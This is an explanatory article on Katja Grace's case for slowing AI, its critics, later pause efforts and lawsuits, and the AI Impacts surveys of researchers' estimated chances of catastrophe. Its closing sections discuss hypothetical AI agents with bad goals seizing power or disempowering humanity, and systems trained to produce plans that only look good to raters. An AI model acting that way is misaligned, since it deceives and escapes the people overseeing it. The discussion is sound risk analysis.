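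A commenter replied that no example on her list combines the three obstacles AI presents: there is no scientific consensus about the danger, stopping would be very expensive, and countries would need to act together quickly. Another answered that the last two have been overcome before, and that raising the first amounts to saying the argument cannot win because it has not won yet. The second commenter also distinguished giving up future gains from destroying what people already have, since nobody was proposing to take away existing chatbots. This answer is fair but limited, because cases where one obstacle was overcome give little evidence about the chance of overcoming all three together.

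### Whether delay would help

Grace argued that delaying AI by even a year or two could be worth a lot, in response to the objection that any delay would be too short to matter. Safety research would continue, and the world's eight billion people would each have another year, of which only a tiny part in total would have to go to something useful. Relations between countries change, and public opinion sometimes changes within weeks, as it did over covid in February 2020, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years. She also doubted that a delay would be limited to a year or two, since regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer.

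Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft, objected that delay could increase the eventual danger by creating an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and better methods. Suppose the computing power a company can afford for one training run doubles every year. After a three-year halt, the first new run could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Researchers would skip the systems in between, where they might have noticed problems while the stakes were lower. Shah also expected restrictions to affect careful companies most. A law aimed at firms trying to build human-level AI would apply to those that openly described their work that way, while others could say they were only making powerful tools.

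The part about hardware is now somewhat weaker. Spending on AI funds much of the growth in chip production and even the reopening of nuclear plants, so a long slowdown would also reduce the investment that creates the overhang. Grace's list of possible measures includes directly limiting the supply of computing power. Better methods are harder to slow because researchers can look for them in small experiments. Another commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would make dangerous AI arrive slightly sooner, by moving talented people from building bigger systems to inventing more efficient ones.

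Grace's essay includes some arguments for speed, such as the argument that safety research might be more useful later, when there are more advanced systems to study. She thought most of these arguments could go either way and did not try to settle them. That leaves a large gap in her case, because the value of a delay depends on what accumulates during it.

Another objection is that regulation would slow safety research along with everything else, or even more. Grace wasn't very worried about ignorant regulators. She argued that clumsy rules would still slow AI down, because breaking things is easier than making them work. But her own examples show that such rules can also hold back safety improvements. The FDA targeted crude old strep mixtures but also discouraged the purified vaccines that its own panel considered safer. According to Korzekwa, restrictions on nuclear plants slowed the experiments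 that would have taught engineers to build safer ones. A limit on the size of new training runs would do less harm to safety research, since researchers could keep studying existing models.

A 2026 proposal was meant to keep the benefits of delay while avoiding some of these problems, by slowing AI so that a year of progress at the 2025 pace would take five to ten years. Safety researchers would still get better systems to study, workers would have time to retrain, and nobody would have to choose the right moment to begin or end a pause. Critics answered that a government could enforce a pause more easily, and that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment. Their argument about enforcement is the stronger one, because an inspector can check whether a large training run is under way, but there is no agreed measure of a year's worth of progress.

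### After the essay

On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI, the essay came ninth of 339 in the nomination vote for the annual review of the best posts of 2022, according to RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote in his review that the essay had probably been very influential, and that he and many others had begun to pursue slowing AI as a goal around the time it appeared. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* calls it "seminal" and describes slowing as far more popular in the community since then. Neither account shows that the essay caused the change, since ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier and was alarming people by itself.

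Habryka thought most of Grace's arguments were good but disliked some of what followed. He considers technology the main force behind humanity's success and sees that as a strong reason not to stop almost any of it. He saw arguments about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation winning support, and thought that anyone who accepted them would also have to oppose many harmless technologies. History gives him some reason to worry that campaigners can start a public reaction they can't control. After the Chernobyl disaster, as Korzekwa noted, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned, when the accident was really an argument for better reactors.

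The first large test was the FLI letter of March 2023. It called for a six-month pause on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company that July. Most of the signatories were asking other people to stop, whereas the biologists of 1974 were asking colleagues in a small field and did most of the restraining themselves.

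Anthropic went further than the others that year by promising to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' dangerous abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement that November, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Companies that try to agree to slow down face a legal problem that the biologists at Asilomar did not. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a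 narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the threat of such suits gives companies a reason to avoid the voluntary coordination Grace hoped for, unless a government organises it.

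## How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace also relies on what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts has surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Trazzi interviewed Grace six weeks after the first results of the 2022 survey came out, and Docker interviewed her about the 2023 survey. In both surveys, the median researcher gave advanced AI a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly for humanity.

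### The two surveys

In 2022, Grace's team randomly selected half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023, they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of six venues, including the original two. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported both surveys in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

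For the main question about risk, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with extinction as the example.

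| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which HLMI has an even chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which full automation of labour has an even chance | 2164 | 2116 |

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers expected HLMI much sooner but did not become more pessimistic about its effects. Surveying more venues does not explain the earlier dates, since researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

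A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of a disaster at 5% or higher, not that 5% of them expect one, as people often think. The median also doesn't show how much they disagree. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that in 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, while 9% put it at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. Many individual researchers were also torn. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

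### How wording changes the answers

"Extremely bad" could cover many things short of extinction, so in 2022 Grace added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions of these questions at random, as well as the main question.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
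|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

The figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second. Extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The same thing happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version and chance was a reasonable explanation, but chance is less plausible now that it has happened again with a much larger sample. AI Impacts suggested another cause, that a specific story can seem more probable than a general one because it is easier to picture.

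Questions about timing produced much larger inconsistencies. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people can. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 forecast for all occupations was 69 years later than the one for all tasks. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know the explanation.

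They also asked the question in two forms. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) also reported a 17-year gap between the two groups, at 29 and 46 years.

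The answers about extinction are steadier than this, but all four questions ask for a percentage, which may affect the answers. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave risks almost a million times smaller when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, published in October 2025. She argued that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Most researchers therefore probably didn't mean one in a million, though some might still lower their answer from 5% to 1% after considering the chance of being killed by lightning.

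### Who responds

About 85% of the people invited did not take part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Grace's team tried to prevent this bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which limits how many could have been committed safety advocates.

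Grace's best reply is that the median stays at 5% among respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little". People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a view of it. Some known biases would also lower the estimate rather than raise it. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, but gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans.

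This defense works better for the median than for the other figures. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. If that is right, the share of respondents who gave more than 10% depends heavily on who took part. But another table lists a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%, so the size of the difference is unclear.

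Even the median is less certain than the FAQ suggests. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. With a 15% response rate, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given that answer. That would take only a moderate difference between the two groups. The true median could easily be 3%, but only a far larger bias would bring it close to zero.

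### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Grace accepts that being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in predicting its effects, and she treats the researchers' numbers as rough guesses. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that they are still useful because governments have to base decisions on some view of the future, whether or not they admit it, and the guesses of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

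The year by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier and 11 moved later, but of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since 2016. Because the forecasts shifted this much after one eventful year, they probably did not rest on firm knowledge.

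Respondents in 2023 thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, which they expected about twenty years after AI could write a bestselling novel. In April 2024, the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field, listed competition mathematics as an area where AI still trailed humans. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result did not settle the forecast, because Olympiad problems already have known solutions, but it is a reason to suspect that respondents were too cautious about mathematics.

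Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked after the event, because nobody would be left to check them. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters have more practice at forecasting, but the AI experts know more about the technology, so neither estimate can simply replace the other.

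### Why other surveys give different answers

Researchers at University College London got a result that appears to contradict Grace's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

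The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction this century and a near certainty of widespread disinformation may well name disinformation as the biggest worry. Similarly, 86% of Grace's respondents in 2023 said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than said so about any other danger on the list. The London team also split related fears into separate categories. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, 2% about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1% about people losing their agency to machines.

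O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides the variety of their opinions, and leaves no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. An open-ended question can show priorities that a list of percentages would miss, but it cannot show how likely people think a disaster is, and someone deciding how much to spend on preventing one needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood.

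The London survey drew on a wider population, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, and offered no payment. Its response rate was 7.6% by the team's count, which includes everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the number of responses the team analysed. At either rate, people with strong opinions could skew the results more than in Grace's surveys.

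People who work on existential risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of an existential risk summit surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers attending, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. A high figure was to be expected, since few people choose such a career if they think the danger is negligible. The question was also broader than Grace's, because it covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, and was not limited to disempowerment as bad as extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

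Beliefs about timing explain some of the remaining disagreement. The summit's median respondent expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2033. In the London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were about five times as likely as those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

AI Impacts has also published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle sums up the researchers' view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

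### What a median of 5% can justify

The surveys show that AI researchers as well as outsiders worry about AI destroying humanity. Even if the true median is 3%, that is a large risk for researchers to see in their own field, and enough to justify spending much more on safety research. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

Respondents estimated how dangerous HLMI would be if it existed, not how much safer it would be if it came ten years later, so the figure does not show that slowing AI would help. They also said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, the current rate by 27% and a faster one by 39%. Grace and colleagues had told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race cannot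 explain the result. This is awkward for Grace, because her best evidence of danger comes from a 2023 survey in which most respondents did not favour slowing down. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems, which suggests that opinion has moved, though the question was different.

The 5% figure is also too imprecise to settle close decisions about policy. A policy barely worth adopting at 5% would clearly not be worth adopting at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is about a thirteenth as high.

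### Grace's own estimate

Grace told Trazzi that her probability for "AI destroys the world" was about 7%, slightly above the median in her survey and well below what many of her colleagues in AI safety believed. Her main source of hope was that those colleagues were probably wrong, and that advanced AI would fail to destroy the world for the same mundane reasons that most things do. Her main worry was that a vast new supply of mental work would go to new minds with their own goals. Her estimate therefore depends partly on how reliable she thinks her own community is.

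She gave a more detailed estimate in an interview for *AI Probability Trees*. She thought there was a 50% chance that by 2040 AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. If that happened, she thought there was a 70% chance that AI agents would control most such tools, a 90% chance that the agents would achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that most of the resources they controlled would serve bad ends. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 16%. This does not mean that she had become twice as worried, since resources could serve bad ends without the world being destroyed.

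Her answers about policy matter more for the case for slowing down. She gave policy a 25% chance of delaying advanced AI by ten years, and thought such a delay would remove 30% of the badness. On those figures, a guaranteed ten-year delay would cut the risk from 16% to 11%. That is a large gain if human survival is at stake, but most of the risk would remain, so someone who shares her numbers has to want better alignment research as well as more time.

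The 50% for bad ends is the least certain step, and Grace had already explained why in an October 2022 essay, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". The essay challenges the three-step argument that she later gave on Hear This Idea. She argues that businesses will want systems that pursue goals to some extent, but not necessarily the relentless maximisers that the argument depends on. She also doubts that the goals will be bad, because AI might learn human values from examples, as image generators learn to draw convincing human faces. She adds that a system that cared only about the near future would have little reason to seize power.

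She also doubts that bad goals would lead to disaster. Humans came to dominate the planet by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned, not through individual intelligence alone, so a cleverer agent would not automatically defeat a society equipped with good AI tools. She adds that the argument for disaster seems to apply to corporations too, which pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do far more than any one person, but have not destroyed the world.

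Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a response defending the basic argument. The comparison with faces is open to challenge because anyone can see when a generated face has gone wrong, which lets its makers correct it, while few people could tell whether a superhuman system's plan for an economy was good. Training might therefore reward plans that merely looked good to the people rating them. A system could also understand human values without adopting them. The comparison with corporations has a similar weakness, because corporations depend on employees who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. Some of that protection against corporate misconduct will disappear as companies hand more of their work to AI.
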